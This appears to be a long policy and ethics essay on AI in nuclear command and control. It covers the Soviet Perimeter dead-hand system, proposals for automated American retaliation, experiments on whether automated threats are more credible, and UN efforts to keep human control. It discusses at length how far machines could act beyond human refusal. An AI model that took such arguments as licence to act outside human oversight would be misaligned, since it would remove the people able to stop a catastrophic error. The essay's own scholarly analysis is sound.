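According to this reply, delegation adds a separate wrong because it removes the last person who could refuse. Abolitionists can accept this without conceding that a human launch order would respect human dignity. Suppose one kidnapper holds a gun to his hostages, while another locks them to a bomb that will explode at noon and throws away the key. Both treat their hostages as things to bargain with, but the second has also made sure that nobody, including himself, can relent.

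The reply is harder to defend if the complaint is only that the victims lose a chance of survival. If there were one chance in a hundred that a leader would refuse to destroy a city of a million people, removing the leader would add 10,000 deaths on average. But if we count deaths, we also have to count those in cases where a frightened leader fires and a machine would not have. The hostages might rather be guarded by a bomb that could explode only if the ransom really had not arrived than by a drunk man with a gun.

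Anyone who thinks delegation is a separate wrong must therefore hold that people are owed a captor who can still relent, regardless of how likely that is to save them. This view is plausible for automatic retaliation, but, like Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, it is no objection to software that only sorts warning data. It also does little to address cases where a leader is in the loop only in name. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat whose remarks Karim reports, warned that the speed of AI could leave less room to deliberate and to calm a crisis.

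### The abolitionists' dilemma

Abolitionists who want a human to keep the power to refuse then have to decide whether to campaign for it. Most nuclear-armed states say they intend to keep human control anyway, so a government that promises it gives up little and appears to be a responsible owner. Its officials can then talk about who should control the weapons instead of whether the state should have them. Opponents of the death penalty face the same difficulty when they ask for less painful methods of execution. They may spare some prisoners agony, but they may also help the state present killing as a medical procedure.

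Staying silent about delegation to AI can also do harm. If abolition takes decades and a badly designed system starts a war in the meantime, the campaigners' consistency will not help the people killed. Someone who believes that the victims' dignity matters can hardly treat their survival as a distraction from abolition.

Diplomats ask for safeguards "pending the total elimination" of nuclear weapons, a phrase they have long used when asking nuclear-armed states to promise not to attack countries without such weapons. Applied to AI, the phrase presents human control as a duty that nuclear-armed states owe for as long as they have the weapons, without implying that they are entitled to keep them. A court can likewise order a kidnapper to feed his captives without approving of the kidnapping. Demands such as General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, can therefore attract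 both states that want abolition and states that only want fewer accidents.

The logic is sound, but a temporary arrangement can last a long time. In 1982 Pope John Paul II judged that deterrence might still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, in effect accepting the weapons themselves "pending" their elimination. Disarmament did not follow, and by 2014 the Holy See was arguing that deterrence had become permanent and no longer had a firm moral basis. Boldrini, whom Karim quotes, pointed out that governments are now paying for weapons designed to operate until 2085 or even beyond 2100. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) puts spending on nuclear arsenals in 2025 at $118.8 billion, 19 percent more than the year before. A rule that applies until elimination may apply for the rest of the century, and by then few people may remember that it was supposed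 to be temporary. The "pending" phrase keeps the abolitionists' position consistent, but it does less to protect their influence unless they also keep pressing for elimination.

### The first review conference

The treaty's parties tried to do both at their first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), the treaty has 75 parties, and the conference also drew 26 other countries that have signed it and 46 observers. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

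Japan also stayed away, and Thurlow criticised its government, arguing that it has a special responsibility to tell the world what the survivors went through. In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) describes a debate in Japan about relaxing its ban on nuclear weapons entering the country, in case the United States wants to deploy a new nuclear cruise missile in East Asia.

Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the parties adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. In the declaration, quoted in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, they warned that building AI and other new technologies into NC3 "could elevate the risks associated with nuclear weapons" and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. Their warning extends beyond the decision to launch and expressly includes early warning.

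In the same declaration, the parties called an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine "imperative". They also rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" (Jiji Press, 2026, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*). They clearly do not approve of nuclear weapons under human command. But the states that would have to act on the demand for human control did not attend, and they are unlikely to take advice on running their arsenals from parties that want to abolish them.

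Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, thinks the conference influenced them all the same. She noted that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had widened its compensation law for victims. Both steps concern past harm and don't affect how either country would launch a weapon. The parties themselves agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities damaged by nuclear tests with offers of money, but put off creating a trust fund.

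### The lives that deterrence may save

Supporters of nuclear deterrence answer that the weapons protect lives by preventing war. The Second World War killed more than 60 million people, and the great powers have not fought one another on anything like that scale since. Supporters say this is because leaders know that a major war could destroy their own countries. If they are right, getting rid of the weapons could bring back the wars they prevent, and people who care about dignity should also count the dead of those wars. A supporter can add that the weapons are meant never to explode, so it is misleading to judge them by what would happen to a city if they did.

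Governments that rely on deterrence still say they want disarmament. IALANA (2026), a lawyers' association that opposes nuclear weapons, quotes a German statement that Germany must concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the European Union, and that NATO has never stood in the way of nuclear disarmament. ICAN's German branch complained that this merely managed the status quo.

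Abolitionists dispute the claim about safety. In a video message to the review conference, reproduced in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), UN secretary-general António Guterres said, "Nuclear weapons do not make us safer." Many abolitionists also think that a threat to destroy a city wrongs its people even if nobody carries it out, because it makes them hostages. Whether a threat can be wrong when it prevents the threatened act is a separate dispute.

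The historical record can't show how many lives deterrence saves. There is no world without nuclear weapons since 1945 to compare with ours, and trade, international institutions and the memory of two world wars may also have helped to keep the peace. Eighty years without nuclear war also don't show that the risk is small. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the world would still have about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for eighty years (0.99^80). At the same rate, the chance of at least one nuclear war before 2085 would also be about 45 percent. Nobody knows the true rate, but supporters of deterrence can fairly reply that nobody knows how many conventional wars would follow abolition either.

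Opponents and defenders of nuclear weapons both have reasons to want fewer false alarms. But those who defend the weapons on the grounds that they save lives will need another reason to keep the launch decision in human hands if letting a machine decide would save more.

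## The view that automation could save lives

A nuclear war would violate the rights of the people it killed, and a state that could have prevented the war but did not would have something to answer for. Supporters of automation can therefore make their case in terms of rights, as their opponents usually do:

1. A state must take reasonable steps to protect people from foreseeable threats to their lives.
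2. Nuclear war is a foreseeable threat, whether someone starts it deliberately or by mistake.
3. Handing a certain task to a machine would make nuclear war less likely than leaving the task to people, and no other available measure would do as well.
4. So a state that refuses to hand over the task fails the people at risk, who can complain that it left them in danger.

If doctors knew that software missed fewer tumours than they did, but still read every scan by eye because they thought patients deserved a human being's attention, the patients whose tumours they missed would be unlikely to feel respected. Similarly, if an exhausted officer misread a screen and started a war, it would be no comfort to the victims that the officer was human. A machine that stopped false alarms from leading to launches would help a state protect its own people and avoid killing foreigners arbitrarily.

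Most of the dispute is about the third premise, though, because nobody has figures for nuclear wars comparable to a hospital's count of missed tumours. That premise also requires a comparison with measures that don't involve AI, such as taking missiles off alert. The Federation of American Scientists workshop report says that the United States has no known agreed metrics for making this comparison. A state that improved its software but kept hundreds of missiles ready to fire within minutes might have chosen the less effective way to protect people.

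### What automation might improve

Most experts who see benefits in nuclear AI do not want it to make the launch decision. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that well-designed automation could reduce false alarms, help to prevent accidents and unauthorised launches, and give leaders more time in a crisis. Better warning could also reduce the risk of missing a real attack. They report that American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing an attack. The two governments might therefore set the same software to different sensitivities, and only the United States would get fewer false alarms.

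AI could also help analysts connect evidence they already have. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, gives the example of the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship. In 1962 American intelligence photographed it loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba just before the missile crisis. Nobody connected the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade an island that probably had nuclear warheads on it. O'Brien thinks software that could make such connections at once would be invaluable, although he firmly opposes automated launch.

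Another argument for automation is that a machine does not panic or want revenge. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, write that AI can weigh the alternatives "in a thoroughly unemotional manner". They add in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) that a president would have to choose a response while moving to a bunker or an aircraft, without ever having practised. Software could remind the president of choices made calmly in peacetime. But a machine also feels no horror at the thought of nuclear war, and Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that people who lack this horror are probably not the best people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

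The less dramatic benefits are more plausible. Lin describes software that predicts when a missile part is about to fail, so that technicians can replace it first. Software could also look for signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, and refer the case to a human reviewer. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that uncrewed aircraft could replace lost satellites, and that communication networks could repair themselves after an attack. If leaders trusted their orders to get through, they would have less reason to fire early.

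Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also lists safer warheads and better monitoring of arms control agreements among AI's possible benefits. But in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he judges that the risks would probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly sped up nuclear decisions or reduced human involvement in launches. He quotes General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but would keep AI subordinate to humans.

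According to Lin, using AI is less risky when mistakes do little harm, businesses already use something similar, people have time to check the output, and there is a clear right answer to check it against. The risk is also lower if the rest of the system can work without the AI and people can contain a failure. Predicting when parts will wear out meets most of these conditions, but launching missiles meets almost none. So the benefits described so far do not justify letting a machine launch them. Supporters of automatic retaliation have to argue that it would deter attacks, or that it would stop frightened leaders from firing too soon.

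### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic retaliation system with Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed a test on 13 November 1984 from interviews with the system's designers and operators and with American officials. The General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station in the Moscow region. The station sent a launch order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. In a war, such rockets would have flown over the Soviet missile fields and launched the missiles below without help from local crews.

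The most detailed account comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped to build Perimeter. According to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, who interviewed him, it worked like this:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies nearly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
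3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether it still has a connection to the General Staff. If it does, and no further signs of attack appear for a set time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because someone is presumably alive to give orders.
4. If the connection is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker.

Former insiders disagree about how much the system left for a person to decide. Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch, meaning that they did not have to, and said that the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human at all. Blair describes a small team carrying out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else was automatic, which sounds less like a decision. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in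 a 1992 interview that nobody needed to push a button (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). Horowitz and colleagues note that some former officials denied that the Soviets ever put a dead hand into service, though these officials may have meant a fully automatic one.

These are the recollections of retired officials, and Yarynich had an obvious reason to make his own creation sound sensible. But Blair, Korobushin and Yarynich all describe at least one human decision, to switch the system on in a crisis. If Yarynich was right, an officer in the bunker would have made a second. That officer might have been a 25-year-old with a checklist, cut off from any commander, whose instruments showed that the country had been destroyed. This falls far short of meaningful human control. Still, some officers who are able to refuse will do so, and Yarynich told Thompson he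 did not know whether he would have launched.

The Soviets kept Perimeter secret, which seems strange for a deterrent. Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former space official, told Thompson that its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who feared losing the chance to retaliate might have launched missiles because of a false alarm caused by a flock of geese. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, because retaliation was possible even if everyone in Moscow died. Waiting also made an attack easier to confirm, since a nuclear explosion at home is far easier to verify than a launch thousands of miles away.

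This is the best argument that automatic retaliation could save lives, because the machine gives people a reason to slow down. But it is unclear whether the Soviets did slow down. In the same interview, Korobushin said the main aim had been to launch as soon as the Soviets detected an attack. Missiles could be ready in 60 seconds, and an order took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country. A government that installs a dead hand but remains ready to fire on warning keeps the existing risk of starting a war by mistake and adds another.

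The United States prepared for the death of its leaders by relying more on people. From 1961 to 1990 it kept an aircraft in the air at all times whose crew could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. Blair reports that American presidents also gave military commanders advance authority to retaliate in some circumstances. An officer could have misused this authority, but these arrangements show that a state can keep the ability to strike back without leaving the decision to a machine.

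Perimeter may still be working. In 2009, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* described it as in place but on lower alert. Lowther and McGiffin cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said more recently that it was working and that Russia had improved it.

### An American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automatic system of its own. A president might have six minutes or less to respond to an attack with hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, or with cruise missiles that radar can barely detect. They considered three other solutions and found drawbacks in each. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could attack first if it had evidence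 that an enemy was preparing to strike. Or it could place missiles close to its adversaries' borders, hoping that equal danger would lead them to negotiate.

Their fourth option was an AI-based system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved, and direct the forces to carry one out. They wrote that it would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch", because it would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, points out that such a system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. The American proposal would have given up Perimeter's safeguard of waiting for one, which avoided the most familiar kind of false alarm, in which satellites or radars report missiles that do not exist.

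In their 2024 article, Lowther and McGiffin explain how people would stay involved. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the option closest to those earlier choices. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to one of those choices and itself authorise the response. The president could switch the system to automatic during a crisis and tell the enemy it had been switched. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin argue that this gives AI no authority to decide, because the president would already have decided.

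In the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, software would decide whether an attack was happening, which of the attacks imagined in advance it most resembled, and therefore whom to kill. Lin writes that no serious proposal would entrust a computer with the actual decision to launch, and Lowther and McGiffin would presumably agree and say that theirs doesn't. But a president who had approved a strike in response to a large Russian attack would not have approved it in response to something the software mistook for one.

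Critics attacked nearly every part of the proposal. O'Brien argued that the new Russian weapons changed little. Over long distances, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives a president more warning, although its target is harder to predict. Russia's nuclear torpedo could threaten coastal cities but could not reach Strategic Command, which is inland in Nebraska. Submarine-launched cruise missiles could already threaten Washington during the Cold War. O'Brien thought mobile command posts and in-flight refueling for the president's aircraft would be a simpler way to protect the United States' ability to respond.

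The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, similarly argued that a country whose submarines or other forces can survive an attack can still retaliate afterwards, so it does not need to do so within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin reply that a second strike means there has already been a first. That is true, but the threat of faster retaliation can protect people from a first strike only by deterring it, and an enemy who expects missiles from surviving submarines already has a strong reason not to attack.

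The evidence the machine would rely on is also a problem. In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), Paul Scharre asks, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" Developers would have to rely on simulations, at least for the attacks themselves. O'Brien writes that an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before a war and destroy many of the sensors once it began. He doubted in 2019 that software could cope with this. Software has since become far more capable, but a better system can still reach the wrong conclusion from false or missing data.

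Requiring several algorithms to agree would help only if they made different mistakes. In 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then received the same data a real attack would have produced. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the data as real. Several well-designed algorithms reading the same tape would probably all have done the same. Someone had to look beyond the data to discover there was no attack.

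Shanahan rejected the idea within weeks of its publication, while he was still running the Pentagon's AI centre. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019), he said that nobody was keener to bring AI into the Defense Department, but that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Someone who doesn't share these doubts could still question the need for an automatic mode, because manual mode would already offer faster detection and a reminder of the president's earlier choices. Automatic mode adds only the ability to respond when the president is dead, cut off, too slow or unwilling, so its value depends mainly on whether it would deter an attack.

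### Whether automatic threats are more credible

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel should win, because the other driver knows that nobody else can swerve. Strategists have long applied this idea to nuclear threats. Carrying out a threat might be suicidal, so an enemy may doubt that a leader would do it, whereas a machine would do it automatically.

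Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find automated threats more credible. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. One version of the threat did not mention nuclear weapons, while in the others Putin promised to launch at least one at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. Either he kept control of the decision to launch, or an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on.

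The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Everyone read the vague threat, and then about half read each of the explicit ones. The share who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after an explicit one. On average, people put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Under the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control.

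The wording may have exaggerated these effects, because participants were told that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this out of a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

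In October 2024 the researchers tested the revised version on 117 members of the British parliament, each of whom read all three threats. On average, they estimated the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague threat, 38.5% when Putin kept control and 39.1% when the system was automatic. The estimated effect of automation, 0.56 percentage points, was not statistically significant. Nor was there a significant difference in the perceived risk of accidents. But the politicians were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. On a seven-point scale, the difference in support was 0.18 points.

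Automation made the politicians more cautious without making them think nuclear use was more likely, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Either explanation could be right, but the effect was small and came from answers about an imaginary crisis, so it is weak support for building such a machine.

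The experiments also concern a different kind of threat from the one Lowther and McGiffin propose. Their system would respond to a nuclear attack on the United States, and an enemy may already expect the United States to retaliate for such an attack. Automation can add more credibility when a threat is otherwise hard to believe, as in the Estonian case, where it helped an invader keep what he had taken. If automatic threats work, they also work for aggressors, and a state that built such a system to protect its people might encourage others to use one against them.

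In practice, an enemy could not be sure that the automatic system was on. Horowitz and colleagues compare a state that cannot prove it has such a system to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it from the car. The other driver sees no reason to swerve, and the first can no longer steer. A state could try to convince the enemy by revealing how the software works, but this might help the enemy disable or deceive it.

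### Intending what one must not do

Even if an automatic threat prevented attacks, making it might be wrong. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka considered a leader who can probably prevent a terrible attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill them for no good purpose and would be wrong. Many people accept that it is wrong to intend an act one knows to be wrong. Yet if the leader does not intend to retaliate, the attack will probably happen and far more people may die.

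Kavka concluded that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. Usually, the main effect of an intention is that the person acts on it, so intending a bad act is bad too. Deterrence is unusual because the leader intends to retaliate in order to prevent the attack that would call for retaliation. Kavka also argued that good people may be unable to form such an intention. A leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong, and who expects to be just as decent after an attack, can't sincerely plan to retaliate. The leader could bluff, but the adversary may find out. Or the leader could deliberately try to become a worse person, one who really would retaliate.

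An automatic system seems to solve this. Decent leaders can switch it on without planning to do anything wrong later, because they will not have to act again, so the threat is sincere even if they are not vengeful.

Warren Quinn's *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985) helps to explain why this might be more than a trick. Quinn asked what could justify ordinary punishment, since it comes too late to prevent the crime. He imagined devices that would detect serious wrongdoing and punish it automatically. People might have a right to set up such devices to protect themselves, much as they may put spikes on a garden wall. If so, the right to create the threat justifies the punishment, which does not need to achieve any further good. On this view, we should judge an automatic retaliation system at the time someone switches it on, when it can still prevent an attack, and not by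 the pointless killing that follows if it fails.

But Quinn's devices would punish people who had been warned and committed the crime anyway. Nuclear retaliation against a city would kill children and others who had no say in the attack, including people who had opposed their government. The right to self-protection would not cover a device that punished burglars by breaking their neighbours' legs, even if it deterred burglary. Quinn's reasoning applies to a system that could strike only the leaders and forces responsible for the attack, but few nuclear weapons could be used so narrowly.

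Someone who switches on an automatic system still has the wrongful intention that foreign civilians will die if certain conditions are met. Similarly, if a homeowner rigs a shotgun to fire at anyone who opens the front door, and it kills a postman, the homeowner can't plead that he was asleep. The automatic system removes the need for a second decision once the conditions are met. This solves Kavka's problem of how a good person can make a sincere threat, but the same moral problem then arises when the person decides to activate the system.

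If activating the system is wrong, it is wrong for a different reason than retaliating is. Retaliating kills people when nothing can be gained by it, whereas activating the system exposes them to a risk of death, perhaps to reduce a larger risk to everyone, including them. People who judge acts by their likely consequences can consistently approve of activating the system while deploring what it would do if deterrence failed. Abolitionists who think that threatening a city makes hostages of its people will say that the wrong begins at activation, even if the system never fires. They object to human threats for the same reason.

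People who accept deterrence but think retaliation would be wrong have a reason to prefer leaving the decision to a human leader, who can choose not to fire. An automatic system deters better than a leader only because it removes that choice. An off switch would restore the choice, but the enemy would then have to guess whether the leader would use it, and the threat would lose much of its extra credibility.

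### When a machine would lower the risk

If the argument is about saving lives, the machine has to prevent more nuclear attacks than it causes. Let A be the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack without the machine, B the yearly chance with it, and F the yearly chance that the machine launches when there has been no attack. Assume that every nuclear use does equal harm, that the risk of mistaken human launches stays the same, and that the chances are small enough to add. The machine then lowers the yearly chance of nuclear use only if B + F is less than A, which means that

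F < A − B.

In words, the rate of false triggers must be lower than the drop in the rate of deliberate attacks. Suppose automation would cut the chance of a deliberate attack from 0.4% to 0.2% a year. The break-even rate is then 0.2% a year, or one false trigger in 500 years. The table shows what happens above and below that rate. All the figures are invented.

| | Deliberate attack, per year | False trigger, per year | Total, per year | Chance of at least one nuclear use in 50 years |
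|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic system | 0.4% | none | 0.4% | about 18% |
| Reliable automatic system | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | about 14% |
| Unreliable automatic system | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | about 22% |

Even a machine that halved the number of deliberate attacks could therefore make nuclear war more likely. If it deterred no additional attacks, which is a real possibility for a country with missile submarines at sea, the break-even rate would be zero.

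Yarynich could fairly object that this calculation leaves out the benefit he cared about most, which is that an automatic system could persuade leaders to wait instead of launching on a false alarm, such as a flock of geese. If the system also prevented mistaken human launches at a rate of 0.1% a year, the break-even rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

Other changes make the test harder to pass. A human leader might decline to retaliate after a real attack, but an automatic system would retaliate. Suppose an attack and the retaliation would each kill the same number of people, and a human leader would retaliate half the time. Total deaths would then average 1.5 times those from the attack alone without the machine, and twice those with it. If a false trigger also led to a full exchange, the break-even rate would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%.

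Nobody could confirm such low rates by watching the machine run. To be 95% confident that false triggers happen less than once in 500 years, we would need to observe about 1,500 years of operation without one. Simulations could cover more time, but only with the kinds of accident that somebody thought to include. Keeping the system off except in crises, as the Soviets apparently did, would leave fewer days on which it could fail. But on those days, sensors would be most likely to pick up strange signals, communications to break down, and the other side to mistake an accidental launch for a deliberate one.

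## The view that people should decide and machines advise

Most nuclear-armed states publicly promise that a human being, not a machine, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They leave room for decision-support systems that could interpret sensor data, rate an alarm or suggest a response. This position appeals to people who otherwise agree on little, including those who believe a machine cannot grasp the value of a life and those who mainly want better software to reduce false alarms. But the human's role has to be more than a formality, and states can promise this more easily than they can guarantee it.

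### What governments have promised

The table gives the main promises as the Arms Control Association quotes them. The Russian wording is an unofficial translation.

| Government and date | Wording | What people would control |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Advice, decision and launch |
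| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Pakistan, in comments to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision, to a higher standard |
| China, November 2025 | People "take the ultimate responsibility" and weapons stay "under human control" | The weapons, with no mention of advice |
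| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps including some before launch |
| Russia, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Advice, decision and launch |

The differences matter most in the minutes before a president decides. If a government promises human control only over "the decision", software could detect a launch, rate the threat, draft three options and recommend one without breaking that promise. Once the president agreed, it could also send the order to missiles that no crew could hold back. If people must also control the actions that inform and execute the decision, they have to judge the alarm before the president hears of it, examine the options, and turn the keys.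 Several people, rather than only the president, could then notice a mistake before it harmed those in the target area.

Even the broader promise is loose, because nobody has defined a "critical" action. Satellite software already raises an alarm without human help, and that alarm is critical to informing a president. The three Western governments presumably mean that an officer will examine the alarm before it goes further, but they did not write that into the promise. In its 2026 version, the United States dropped the phrase "all actions critical to" and promised a human in the loop "in all cases". That could mean there will be no exceptions, or that one officer somewhere in the warning chain is enough. Congress included its own version in a defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, but the passage on human action covers only carrying out a president's decision.

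Pakistan supports meaningful human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it. But Russia opposed putting the phrase into international agreements, arguing in December 2024 that international law does not clearly define it. Russia did say that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force.

As of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put human control into practice, according to the Arms Control Association. Outsiders cannot easily tell what each state does. In a paper on China, India and the United States, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found official statements so unclear that it relied partly on technical journals, news and industry reports to work out where people might be exercising control. It treats these reports as crucial for any comparison (SIPRI 2026).

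### Why states that promise human control voted against it

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments about a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Mexico's delegate warned the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on such drafts first, that ignoring the risks could end in catastrophe. He also said the proposal would create no new process and need no extra money (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025).

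On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, in which member states demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI in these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and asked them to explain how they carry out such policies, as far as national security allows. The resolution is not legally binding, but its demand covers whole systems, including early warning, so it goes further than the promise that China and the United States made in 2024.

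The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Several of these governments had already promised much of what the Assembly was demanding. In a joint statement, France explained its own vote and those of Britain and the United States. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, they objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command. China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. Pakistan complained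 that the text left out risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and disclose information about them.

The Western complaint has some basis. In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly mentions benefits from AI in verifying disarmament and making it more transparent, but not in reducing false alarms. Governments friendlier to the proposal noticed this too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan explains that it abstained because the text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text could have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Still, the demand does not stop a state from using AI to improve its warning system, provided people control and oversee it. A government that believes in both human control and better software could have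 voted yes and explained its reservations, as Switzerland did.

The opponents never had to vote on human control by itself. States in the Assembly can request separate votes on paragraphs they dislike, but Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists separate votes on only two parts of this text. A passage about AI's technical failings passed by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions. Eight states voted against the other part, which put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

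All this suggests that the nuclear-armed states objected less to human control than to other governments setting the terms. RSIS similarly reads the votes as an attempt to prevent new expectations about these states' conduct. The American vote on a different resolution fits this reading. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted against a broader text on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier.

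A government might still keep its promise while refusing to let others supervise it. But if people are owed human control because a nuclear strike might kill them, they should be able to ask whether they are getting it. A policy that a government can drop or reinterpret in secret gives them no way to complain. Egypt's delegate, who voted for the resolution, regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-armed states had still "elected to turn their back".

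The agenda item allowed the Assembly to return to the subject at the session that opened in September 2026, but the resolution set no procedure for the work. Switzerland had complained about this when it voted in favour. The broader resolution also led to three days of informal talks between governments on military AI in general, held in Geneva in June 2026. These were the first such talks under UN auspices, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

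### Three jobs for the person in the loop

The value of a promise to keep a human in the loop depends on what that person can do. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) give the person three jobs: to catch failures, to answer for the decision and to act as a moral agent.

An officer catches a failure by noticing, for example, that the software reports a missile where radar shows none, and by stopping the warning from going further. To answer for a decision, a person must be able to give reasons for it and take the blame if it was wrong. A responsibility gap exists when a machine has caused a wrong for which no person can fairly be held to account. Acting as a moral agent means weighing whether to kill people at all, with the freedom to refrain even when the warning is true.

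These jobs require different abilities, and different people may do them. A warning officer may be good at spotting errors but has no say in whether to retaliate, while a president can take responsibility for a strike without being able to tell whether the alarm was real. A second machine might catch some of the first machine's failures, perhaps better than an officer could, but it could not be ashamed of what it had done or decide that revenge was pointless. So evidence that machines catch more errors would not, by itself, show that people are unnecessary.

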